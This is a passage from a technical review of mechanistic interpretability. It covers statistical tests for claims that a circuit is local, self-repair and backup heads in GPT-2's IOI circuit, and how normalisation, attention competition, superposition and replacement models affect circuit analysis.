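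Suppose a researcher tests each of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit for a non-zero effect at the 5% level. If none has an effect, about six will still appear to have one, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 99.8%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each head would need a *p*-value below 0.0004.

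Correcting for multiple tests is more demanding with random controls, because the number of controls limits how small a *p*-value can be. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares each ablation with 500 random ones, so its smallest possible *p*-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. That is low enough after a correction for eight tests, but not for 118 heads, which would need at least 2,359 random ablations before any head could pass the corrected threshold.

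The claim that all 118 heads lie below the limit requires every head to pass its own test, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. If some head's true effect is at or above the limit, that head has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of falsely claiming locality is also at most 5%, however many heads are tested.

Requiring every outside head to pass makes a true claim harder to establish. If every head's effect is safely below the limit and each head has a 95% chance of passing, all of them will pass only about 0.2% of the time, assuming independence. Using more prompts fixes this. Moving the heads that fail into the circuit and reporting that the rest passed would use the same data to draw the boundary and to test it, so the new circuit needs to be tested on a fresh set of prompts.

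In their minimality test, Shi and colleagues take as the null hypothesis that an edge matters, and they divide the significance level by the number of edges they test. With 1,041 edges, the *p*-value for an edge must be below 0.00005 before they call it unnecessary. This correction makes it easier for a circuit to pass with a superfluous edge, and more so the larger the circuit is.

Bounding each component's effect also does little to bound their joint effect. If 118 heads each had an effect just below 0.10 logits in the same direction, the effects could sum to nearly 12 logits, more than three times GPT-2 small's whole preference for the right name. If the heads are redundant, their joint effect could exceed even that sum. A locality claim about the outside components as a group requires the faithfulness test, with the same kind of bound on its result.

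### Effects that disappear in the average

All the bounds so far are on the average effect over prompts. An outside head that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. With 1,000 prompts, its upper bound would be about 0.05, so it would pass at a limit of 0.10 even though it changes the logit difference on every prompt by ten times that limit.

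The component in the worked example has a milder form of the same problem. If its effects are normally distributed with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.30, they exceed 0.10 in either direction on about 74% of prompts. The component still passes because the limit applies only to the mean.

Kramár and colleagues also observed a few components that have a substantial effect on only one prompt, for instance because they respond to a particular name in the IOI task. Averaging over all the names makes these components look unimportant. They point out that whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone studying the general mechanism for choosing a name can reasonably leave these components out, but someone monitoring a model for rare failures needs to include them.

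A claim about individual prompts needs a different measure. One can average the absolute changes, so that increases and decreases don't cancel, or count the prompts on which the change exceeds the limit. If it exceeds the limit on none of 200 randomly chosen prompts, one can be 95% confident that it does so on less than about 1.5% of the population they came from. Sampling more prompts can lower this bound but not to zero, so a guarantee for every input in a range would require a proof.

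## Why do outside components take effect when part of the circuit is removed?

In the IOI circuit, three name mover heads copy the right name to the output, so removing them ought to do serious damage. It does surprisingly little. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, replacing their outputs with zeros lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. (The starting value is below the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on a different set of prompts.)

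The model keeps most of its preference for "Mary" because the contributions of other heads change. Researchers call this self-repair. It shows up in the heads' direct effects, which are what their outputs add to the logit difference, excluding any effect through later components.

| Heads | Direct effect in the intact model | After removing the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
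| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backup name movers roughly tripled their contribution. But the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, compensated for slightly more of the loss than the backups did. Their net effect had been against the right name, and after the removal it was slightly in favour of it. So self-repair could consist of inactive heads becoming active, of active heads suppressing the right name less, or of both.

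### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers in 2022 by removing the name movers and looking for heads that took over. This kind of self-repair doesn't depend on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, where one early guess was that it had produced the backup heads.

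"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, and ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often increased its direct effect, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers responded too. In the intact model these layers lower the logit of the model's top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers accounted for more of the response to early ablations, while by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLP layers.

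McGrath and colleagues use a small model to distinguish erasure from self-repair in the narrow sense. Let *u* be the input, let one component compute *x* = *u*, and let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* is the response of a later component. In erasure, *f* = −*x*, so the later component cancels the earlier one and *y* is always 0. In self-repair, *f* is 0 while *x* has its normal value and becomes *u* when ablation sets *x* to 0, so *y* is always *u*. Ablating *x* leaves the output unchanged in both cases. An experimenter who sees only the output can't tell whether the later component has taken over for the earlier one or stopped cancelling it.

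Both of these studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where both changes concern the logit of the correct next token. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired 0.3.

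Many heads in the later layers were partly repaired in this sense, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the correct logit even rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% of the repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output, but warn that this figure is only a rough guide. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that behave like the late MLP layers in Chinchilla. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7*x*, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

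To explain the backup heads, they also speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one does it and signals that it no longer needs doing. If someone removes that head, the signal is absent and a later head does the job. In support, they report that the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text, and that they begin to copy names in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers read. But other heads don't seem to compensate when previous token heads or induction heads are removed, so this explanation can't apply to every part of a circuit.

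### Measuring each head twice

To find backup components systematically, *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares the effect of each component before and after the removal of a main set *S*, such as the three name movers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the intact model, ablate one candidate head *u*, and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate *S* and use the resulting output as a new baseline.
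3. Ablate *S* and *u* together, and measure how much the output changes from that baseline.
4. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 3, and rank the heads by the result.

If *z<sub>X</sub>* stands for the model's logits after ablating the set *X*, the score is

$$\mathrm{growth}(u)=\mathcal E\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal E\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

𝓔 measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the predictions, and 𝓔 is zero in that case. Because 𝓔 covers the whole vocabulary, it can be computed without specifying a right answer. The subtraction cancels the importance a head already had, so a head that matters equally before and after the removal scores zero, however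 large its effect.

A small construction shows why the second measurement is necessary. Let *q* be 1 when the main set is present and 0 when it is gone, let *b* be a backup and *n* an irrelevant component, both with activation 1, and let the output be

$$y=q+(1-q)\,b$$

With values of 0 and 1, this is the earlier network max(*a*, *b*) with *q* in place of *a*. Ablating *b* therefore changes the output only once the main set is removed, and ablating *n* never changes it. In the intact model, *b* and *n* have the same activation, zero gradient and no effect when ablated, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish them.

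The proof applies to a perfectly dormant backup, but the IOI backups together contribute +0.57 in the intact model. It also doesn't rule out other ways of using the intact model to identify backups. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers identifies the backups almost as well as the new method. Ranking them by how much they attend to the right name works slightly better than the new method, but requires knowing what a name mover does.

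### How well the comparison works

The main test was whether the ranking puts the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so guessing gives 0.5. The new ranking scored 0.941. The best method that examined heads one at a time in the intact model, a version of AtP\* (the improved form of attribution patching), scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after the removal gave 0.758. Calculating the AtP\* score before and after the removal and subtracting gave 0.938, so most of the gain comes from comparing the two states.

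Although the ranking's AUC was 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. Others may help with the repair without having been identified as backups.

Any severe ablation might make the same heads take effect. To check this, the paper searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. With these as the main set, the ranking recovered the backups with an average AUC of only 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. So the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

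The main test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues also found the backups by removing the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore used the intact model alone to build a second list of heads that attend to the right name and could copy it but contribute little. The list had only five heads, three of them known backups. The ranking recovered this list with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

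The damage from removing heads together gives further evidence that the name movers and backups can replace one another:

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when each is removed alone | Drop when all are removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 components together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, because each group masks the importance of the other. With both groups removed, the logit difference was still about 1.27 and the model got 71% of the prompts right, so something besides the known backups clearly also supports the task.

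A separate experiment checked that the backups' response does some of the repair. With the name movers removed, the experimenters fixed the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model, so the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct effects had risen. The drop was presumably smaller than 1.11 because other parts of the model adjusted again.

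### How incomplete the circuit is

The comparison can also show how much a circuit leaves out. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a variant of Wang and colleagues' incompleteness score. The score is the gap between how far the logit difference falls when the name movers are removed from the isolated circuit and how far it falls when they are removed from the full model.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
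| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the eight known backups | 0.30 |
| With the eight top-ranked heads | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that have the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 |

Adding the eight top-ranked heads cut the gap roughly in half, a larger reduction than adding the known backups produced. The last set reduced the gap even more, although only one of its eight heads was a known backup. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the added heads are the right ones, because unrelated heads with large effects can also bring the two drops closer together.

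In another check, the experimenters removed the name movers along with either the eight top-ranked heads or the known backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on an average prompt, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the top-ranked ones. By this measure the top-ranked heads were modestly better than random heads, although the predicted probabilities matched much better.

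Nobody has a list of known backups for other models, so the paper tested eight models from six families, with 160 million to eight billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. The main set was the four strongest induction heads. In all eight models, removing ten more heads chosen by the ranking did more damage than removing ten random ones, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

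These results are weaker evidence for the method than the ones from GPT-2 small. Averaged over the families, AtP\* did slightly more damage than the method (6.9 times as much as random heads, against 6.7) without measuring anything after the removal. Taking the next-strongest induction heads also did more damage than the method in three of the models. Damage is also a poor guide to which heads are backups. The paper argues this for the IOI task, where the sets that hurt performance most were the least like the known backups. A more direct test compared each head's score with the repair lost when that head was prevented from responding. Across 12 combinations of prompts and main sets, the correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

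### A response that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes instead that a later component already counteracts the main one in the intact model, and that ablating the main one removes this opposition without switching any component on. To test this, the paper varies the strength of the main component's signal instead of just deleting it.

The experiments use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise worded alike. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) judge whether each statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carry a little over half of the verdict. These neurons are the core. If a core neuron's activation is *a*(*x*) on one statement and *a*(*x′*) on its partner, the experimenter sets it to

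$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\quad \Delta=a(x')-a(x)$$

The dose λ measures how much of the normal signal remains. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation. At λ = 0 its activation is halfway between its values on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite statement.

Deleting a neuron sets λ to a value the experimenter doesn't know. Suppose the neuron's activation is 0.75 on a true statement and 1.25 on the false partner, so that *m* is 1 and Δ is 0.5. Setting the activation to zero corresponds to λ = 4 on the true statement, which makes the signal for "true" four times as strong as normal. On the false statement, it corresponds to λ = −4.

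To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, the experimenter replaces its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, whose core receives the mirror-image treatment. The contribution *E* is the resulting fall in the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. A negative *E* means that the unit was working against the right verdict. For doses between −1 and 1, the paper proposes the law

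$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is the unit's contribution at λ = 0, which must come from sources other than the core's signal. The slope γ is how much the unit's contribution changes when the dose increases by 1. The paper calls a unit a counterweight if γ is negative, since it counteracts the core, and a relay if γ is positive, since it passes the core's signal on. The fitted version allows "own" to differ between true and false statements but uses the same γ for both.

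Take an invented unit with own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5:

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution of the later unit |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | Normal | −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 |
| λ = 0 | Doesn't distinguish the two statements | −0.5 |
| λ = −1 | Signals the opposite answer | −0.5 + 1.5 = +1.0 |

According to the law, the unit responds to the core in the same way from λ = 1 to λ = −1, by opposing whatever the core signals. When the core signals the wrong answer, this opposition supports the right one. Someone who compared only those two values of λ would therefore see a harmful unit become helpful.

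### How far the law holds

The paper reports tests of 81 later units, selected because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The ratio of counterweights to relays is little evidence about networks in general, since a different selection of units could change it.

The lines also predicted contributions at two doses not used in the fit, λ = ½ and λ = −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. However, both doses lie between fitted points, so any reasonably smooth curve would do well. A quadratic fitted the new points considerably better than the line, although the curvature was slight. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and the linear law no longer holds.

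For the IOI task, the core was two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9 (heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, counting from zero). Ten heads from the published circuit come late enough for the intervention to affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, was by far the strongest, with a slope of −0.89. The next largest slope was −0.13, for the backup head 11.2.

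Two of the other three, both backups, showed no measurable response. The third, the other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response. When the experimenters also controlled 10.7, 11.10's response became nearly straight and almost four times as steep, which suggests that 10.7 had been absorbing much of the change before it reached 11.10.

These IOI results come from ten heads and depend on the analysis. Two of the heads fail the test if the measurements at the normal dose are left out, while all ten pass if the reference is defined differently. The larger experiments cover one task, with the answer read at a single token. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that the law may not carry over to other tasks, especially those with longer generated text.

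### Switching on or letting go

The two accounts agree on a good deal. Both describe repair as a response to the loss of a particular signal, and both find that normalisation explains little of it. Holding normalisation fixed left about 80% of the backups' growth in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units it checked. (The 30% of Rushing and Nanda refers to the repair of many different heads on ordinary text, so these figures needn't conflict.)

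They also differ less than their wording suggests, because the paper on doses defines a counterweight by its slope. A unit with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.2 contributes +0.1 in the intact model and +0.3 when the core's signal is gone. Its negative slope makes it a counterweight by that definition, but its contribution always favours the right answer, so it looks just like a weak backup whose contribution triples. The known IOI backups as a group fit this description better than they fit the invented unit above, since their direct effect is already positive in the intact model.

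The predictions differ most clearly for a unit that has no effect in the intact model. Under the law, *E*(1) = own + γ = 0 for such a unit, so either both terms are zero and the unit has no effect at any dose, or they cancel exactly and its contribution grows as soon as the core's signal weakens. The contribution of a unit that switches on would instead stay at zero until the signal fell below some level, which is λ = 0.5 in the table's invented numbers.

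| Dose | Irrelevant unit | Unit with own = 1.5, γ = −1.5 | Unit that switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three look the same in the intact model, and completely removing the signal doesn't distinguish the last two. Conditional co-ablation would give both a high score, and its formal example doesn't distinguish them either. If *q* can take values between 0 and 1, the backup in *y* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*b* contributes 1 − *q*, which is linear in *q*.

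In one experiment, *Conditional Co-Ablation* scaled down the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured the additional damage from ablating a backup at each step. The averages were 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, so the response grew almost evenly from the first step. This favours a standing response over a switch. But an average can also rise evenly if eight heads switch on at eight different levels, or if one head switches on at different levels on different prompts. The dose law has the same limitation, because its points are also averages over prompts.

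The evidence on head 10.6 conflicts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses it as its example of a dormant backup, with a direct effect that rises from +0.07 to +0.21 when three name movers are deleted. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports it as one of the two backups with no measurable response, but that experiment altered only two of the name movers, kept them within their normal range, and measured the effect of swapping the head's activation. These differences could explain the conflict. The head might act as a switch that responds only to a larger loss than the doses produced, or it might respond to the third name mover.

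An experiment to distinguish the accounts would start with heads like this one, which have almost no effect in the intact model and a high growth score. It would weaken all three name movers in small steps, mostly near their normal strength, and measure each head's contribution separately on every prompt, with normalisation held fixed. A contribution that stayed flat before rising would support switching on, while one that rose immediately, in proportion to the lost signal, would support a standing response.

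Both accounts are probably partly true of the IOI circuit as a whole. The strong slope of 10.7 fits the finding that heads other than the backups supplied about half of the repair, and "easing off" naturally describes what a negative name mover does. The backups also grow, but whether to call this switching on depends on measurements that nobody has yet made.

### When a locality claim needs a condition

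Suppose someone proposes an IOI circuit that leaves out the eight backups. Removing all eight from the intact model lowers the logit difference by 0.30, about 12%, so they count as irrelevant under an effect threshold of 15%. To confirm that the circuit produces the behaviour, the researcher then removes the three name movers from the full model, which keeps 89% of its logit difference. This small drop understates the name movers' importance, because with them gone, ablating the backups lowers the logit difference by another 1.02 (the joint drop of 1.30 minus the 0.28 already lost), more than three times as much as before.

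So the circuit can be right about the intact model and wrong about the model under the intervention that someone uses to test it. The locality claim for the intact model doesn't become false when the name movers are gone. It simply doesn't cover that case. A claim that is meant to cover it has to state which parts of the circuit are missing, in addition to the behaviour, the inputs, the kind of intervention and the size of effect:

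$$\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[s(M\setminus K)\big]-\mathbb E\big[s\big((M\setminus K)\mid do(a=\tilde a)\big)\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon,\qquad K\subseteq C,\; a\notin C$$

With *K* empty, this is the ordinary claim. With the name movers as *K*, it fails for the backups at the threshold of 15%.

Such a failure is easier to discover if the outside unit has a net effect in the intact model. A unit that already opposes the behaviour, like 10.7, has a large effect there, so an ordinary out-of-circuit intervention will find it. The same intervention will miss a unit that is dormant or whose two terms cancel, so researchers have to look for it after removing part of the circuit.

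Rushing and Nanda think repair is only a minor problem for finding circuits. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so an important component will generally still look important when repair hides part of its effect. They expect mistakes mainly with borderline components, or on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete. IOI seems to be such a task, at least for the name movers.

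The consequences are more serious for someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting its circuit, because they need to know what the rest of the network does after the deletion. Studying the intact model may not show this. The response also depends on which part is deleted. When the main set was the S-inhibition heads instead of the name movers, the growth ranking recovered the eight backups with an AUC of only 0.69. Anyone looking for backups therefore has to repeat the search for each part of the circuit they plan to remove.

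## How can a change far from the circuit reach its output?

An outside component can also change the output of an intact circuit. Some operations that a transformer performs on the residual stream, such as rescaling it, depend on everything in the stream, including what outside components add.

### Rescaling the stream

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before an attention head or MLP layer reads it. In the simplest version, the model divides the stream *h* by its length, apart from a constant factor:

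$$\hat h=\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the entries first. Every component's output is part of *h*, so every component affects the length.

Suppose a circuit writes 3 in its own direction and an outside component writes 4 at right angles to it. Their sum has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the circuit's normalised signal is 3/5, or 0.60. If the outside component writes 12 instead, the length is about 12.4 and the signal falls to 0.24, although the value in the circuit's direction is still 3. Removing the outside component raises the signal to 3/3, or 1. This is one way an isolated circuit can outperform the full model.

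The damage depends on where the rescaling happens. Rescaling just before the output shrinks all the logits by the same factor (apart from fixed biases), so it can't change which name the model prefers. In the IOI task, a drop from 0.60 to 0.24 would reduce the logit difference from 3.56 to about 1.44 and the odds in favour of "Mary" from 35 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The model would still get the answer right, but a locality claim about the logit difference would fail. Rescaling can do more damage earlier in the network, because a neuron that responds only to signals above 0.5 would respond to 0.60 but not to 0.24.

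Trained models may use this route. The length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in GPT-2 and several other model families, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports the same growth in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. The paper mentions a conjecture that this growth makes room for new information. Later layers write at a larger scale, and normalisation then shrinks the older information, so no layer has to delete it. If so, a signal from an early layer survives only if other components keep amplifying it, and a circuit that omits those components is incomplete.

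An experimenter can test for this route by reusing the lengths from the clean run. With the length fixed at 5, raising the outside write from 4 to 12 leaves the signal at 0.60. Normalisation explained only a minor part of self-repair, so it is probably not the main route in most cases. However, the self-repair studies measured responses to a damaged circuit rather than to a change outside an intact one.

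### Competition for attention

An attention head gives each position it can read from a score *s* and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so raising one score lowers the weight on every other position. Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" a score of 2 and two other words a score of 0 each, so "Mary" gets 79% of the weight. If an outside component changes the stream at one of the other words and raises its score to 3, the weight on "Mary" falls to 26%. The information about "Mary" is still in the stream, but the head now mostly copies from the other word. If that word is "John", the model's answer can change, whereas rescaling just before the output can never change it.

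A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token is harder to disturb. If the score for "Mary" were 8, the same change would lower its weight only from 99.9% to 99.3%. The head's normal attention pattern is therefore a rough guide to how easily changes elsewhere can disturb it.

The IOI prompts with a second "Mary" are a natural example, because the S-inhibition heads attended to the extra name. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a subtler dependence in a one-layer network with two heads. The information a head should copy from one token depends on other tokens that the head isn't attending to, and the outputs of the two heads form interference patterns. A researcher who studied one head alone would miss part of how the network solves the task.

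Softmax makes positions compete for attention, but this competition may explain little of the effect of a particular intervention outside the circuit. To measure its share, an experimenter can hold all attention patterns at their values from the clean run and repeat the intervention. The part of the effect that disappears depended on changes in attention.

### Shared directions

A feature, such as "is written in French", can correspond to a direction in the residual stream. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions overlap. This is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting interference as what happens when a component that reads along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features active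 on the same input.

For example, five features can share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon, an arrangement that Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) observed in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a write of size *a* for one feature adds 0.31*a* to the reading of each neighbour. A network can suppress small amounts of interference with a nonlinear readout, for instance one that subtracts 0.35 (an invented number) and replaces negative results with 0:

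$$\text{reading of a neighbour}=\max(0,\;0.31a-0.35)$$

The neighbour's reading is 0 at *a* = 1 and 0.89 at *a* = 4. If the neighbour belongs to a circuit and the large write comes from outside it, the circuit receives a signal that has no basis in the text. The subtraction also lowers the reading of a feature with a true value of 1 to 0.65.

This protection works well only if features are rarely active together. If both of a feature's neighbours are active at a normal strength of 1, their contributions add up to 0.62, and the feature reads 0.27 instead of 0. An intervention can therefore cause interference without using extreme values, by activating an outside feature on an input where that feature would normally be inactive.

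*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) reports mild interference of this kind in a network with five features in two dimensions. The method looks for "subnetworks", which are directions in parameter space (ways of changing many weights together) that affect the output on only some inputs. Pushing the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the output on inputs containing its feature, but also slightly changed the output on inputs with overlapping features.

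Overlapping directions also create unintended connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly call these interference weights, and define them either by how far the actual weights depart from the ideal ones or by whether removing a connection makes the network worse. They trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions from two random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both versions, while the interference weights in one version were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them. They describe all the results in their note as preliminary.

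*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identifies a harmful connection in a trained one-layer transformer. After "ACETYLCHOL" and the token "IN", the right continuation is "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so it can only make predictions worse. The connection does little harm because other paths lower that logit again, and its effect on the predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the strongest connections from the same token.

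Most connections in this network have very little effect on its predictions for ordinary text. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which means the probability of the right token fell by about 1%. This supports locality on such text, but it is weaker evidence about interventions, because the connections were ranked using the network's training text. If an experimenter drives a feature outside the circuit far above its usual level, a connection that hardly mattered before can become important.

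### Units outside their normal range

Some units respond only to large changes. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, *x* − 2), and *x* stays between 0 and 1.5 on all the inputs that a locality claim covers. An outside change that moves *x* from 1 to 1.5 leaves the neuron's output at 0, but an intervention that moves *x* to 5 raises it to 3, which later layers may pass on to the circuit. Measuring the gradient would not have revealed this, since it is 0 over the whole normal range. The hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe work in the same way, and this may partly explain why the logic-gate circuits fail at extreme values.

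Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey tested how far such a change can go before it has side effects. They trained a network with four hidden layers of ten neurons to square five numbers separately, and their method found a subnetwork for each number. Moving the weights along one subnetwork strongly changed the predictions that depended on it and had only a minor effect on the rest. When they moved the weights far enough, other predictions also changed, but much less than the relevant ones. The experiment changed weights instead of activations, and the five calculations were independent, which is rarely true of behaviours in a language model.

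Neuroscientists have the same problem when they silence part of a brain. Otchy and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that briefly silencing one brain area in rats and another in songbirds severely disrupted learned movements and songs. Yet the same skills survived or recovered after those areas were permanently removed. In the songbirds, brief silencing also disturbed a second area further along the pathway, but this area returned to normal within days of a permanent removal. A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so it cannot readjust in this way. An ablation may therefore make a behaviour seem to need the missing component more than it does, as brief silencing did in the animals.

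### Parts that the circuit leaves out by construction

Some circuits omit part of the computation from the start, because researchers trace them in a simplified copy of the network. Ameisen and colleagues trained "transcoders" to imitate the MLP layers of the 18-layer model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The transcoders have up to millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. When the best copy of the 18-layer model ran by itself, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a set of non-trivial prompts.

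To study a single prompt, researchers make a closer copy of the model, called a local replacement model. They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants, and freeze the attention patterns and the lengths used for normalisation at their values on that prompt. The copy then produces exactly the same output as the original. They trace which features contributed to that output and remove the less important ones. By default, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

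The copy matches the real model exactly on the original prompt by construction, so the match can't support the hypothesised circuit. The copy's frozen values and constants are correct for that prompt, but they stay fixed when something changes. If an outside component acts by lengthening the residual stream vector or redirecting attention, that effect will be missing from the copy, even if it is large in the real model.

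The part that a circuit omits can be the most important one. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the correct answer was (B) 1945. The resulting circuit attributed the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens after "(b)", but didn't explain why the model chose that option over the others. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seem to mark the correct answer, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They suspect that the features work by directing attention, which the method doesn't explain. For an obfuscated request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

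#### Does the copy predict the effect of a change?

Ameisen and colleagues changed the same feature in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed about 37° apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. That angle alone implies an error of at least about 0.36, however well the sizes match, so most of the error at that point comes from the difference in direction.

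Further on, the mismatch grew considerably, and the size of the change could be badly wrong even when its direction was similar. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes this. They also froze attention in the original model for this comparison, so the result leaves out any disagreement caused by shifting attention. Agreement with the freely running model could be worse.

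A second check gave more favourable results. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another in the circuit had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of ablating the first feature. In the three plotted examples, few pairs had a small predicted influence but a large real effect, which would be evidence against locality. But this experiment, too, measured the response of other features and did not bound the effect on the final output.

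#### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A copy can match a network's outputs and still compute them in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

$$y_i=\max(0,x_i)+\max(0,-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on varied inputs easily learned this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 in the rest. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this input and produced the matching output directly, although the original network does nothing special with it. The training method favours solutions with few active features, and memorising one answer uses fewer features than doing three separate calculations.

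The copy and the original network give different outputs when one input changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memorising feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs. For (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. For (0.9, 1, 1) it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the original network gives (0.9, 1, 1). A researcher who trusted the copy would wrongly conclude that the first input affects the second and third outputs of the original network.

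Olah suggests also training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. In the toy network this removed the memorising feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. The method may not transfer easily to larger models. A transcoder could learn to match the Jacobian in misleading ways, and superposition adds small responses that a good explanation perhaps shouldn't copy. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary and have low confidence in its claims.

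### Are rounding errors small outside interventions?

Computers store activations with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the result. That order can depend on the type and number of graphics processors, and on how many prompts they process together (the batch size). One could therefore regard a change of hardware as a small, accidental intervention on components throughout the model. If components outside a circuit can influence it, their rounding errors might change its behaviour.

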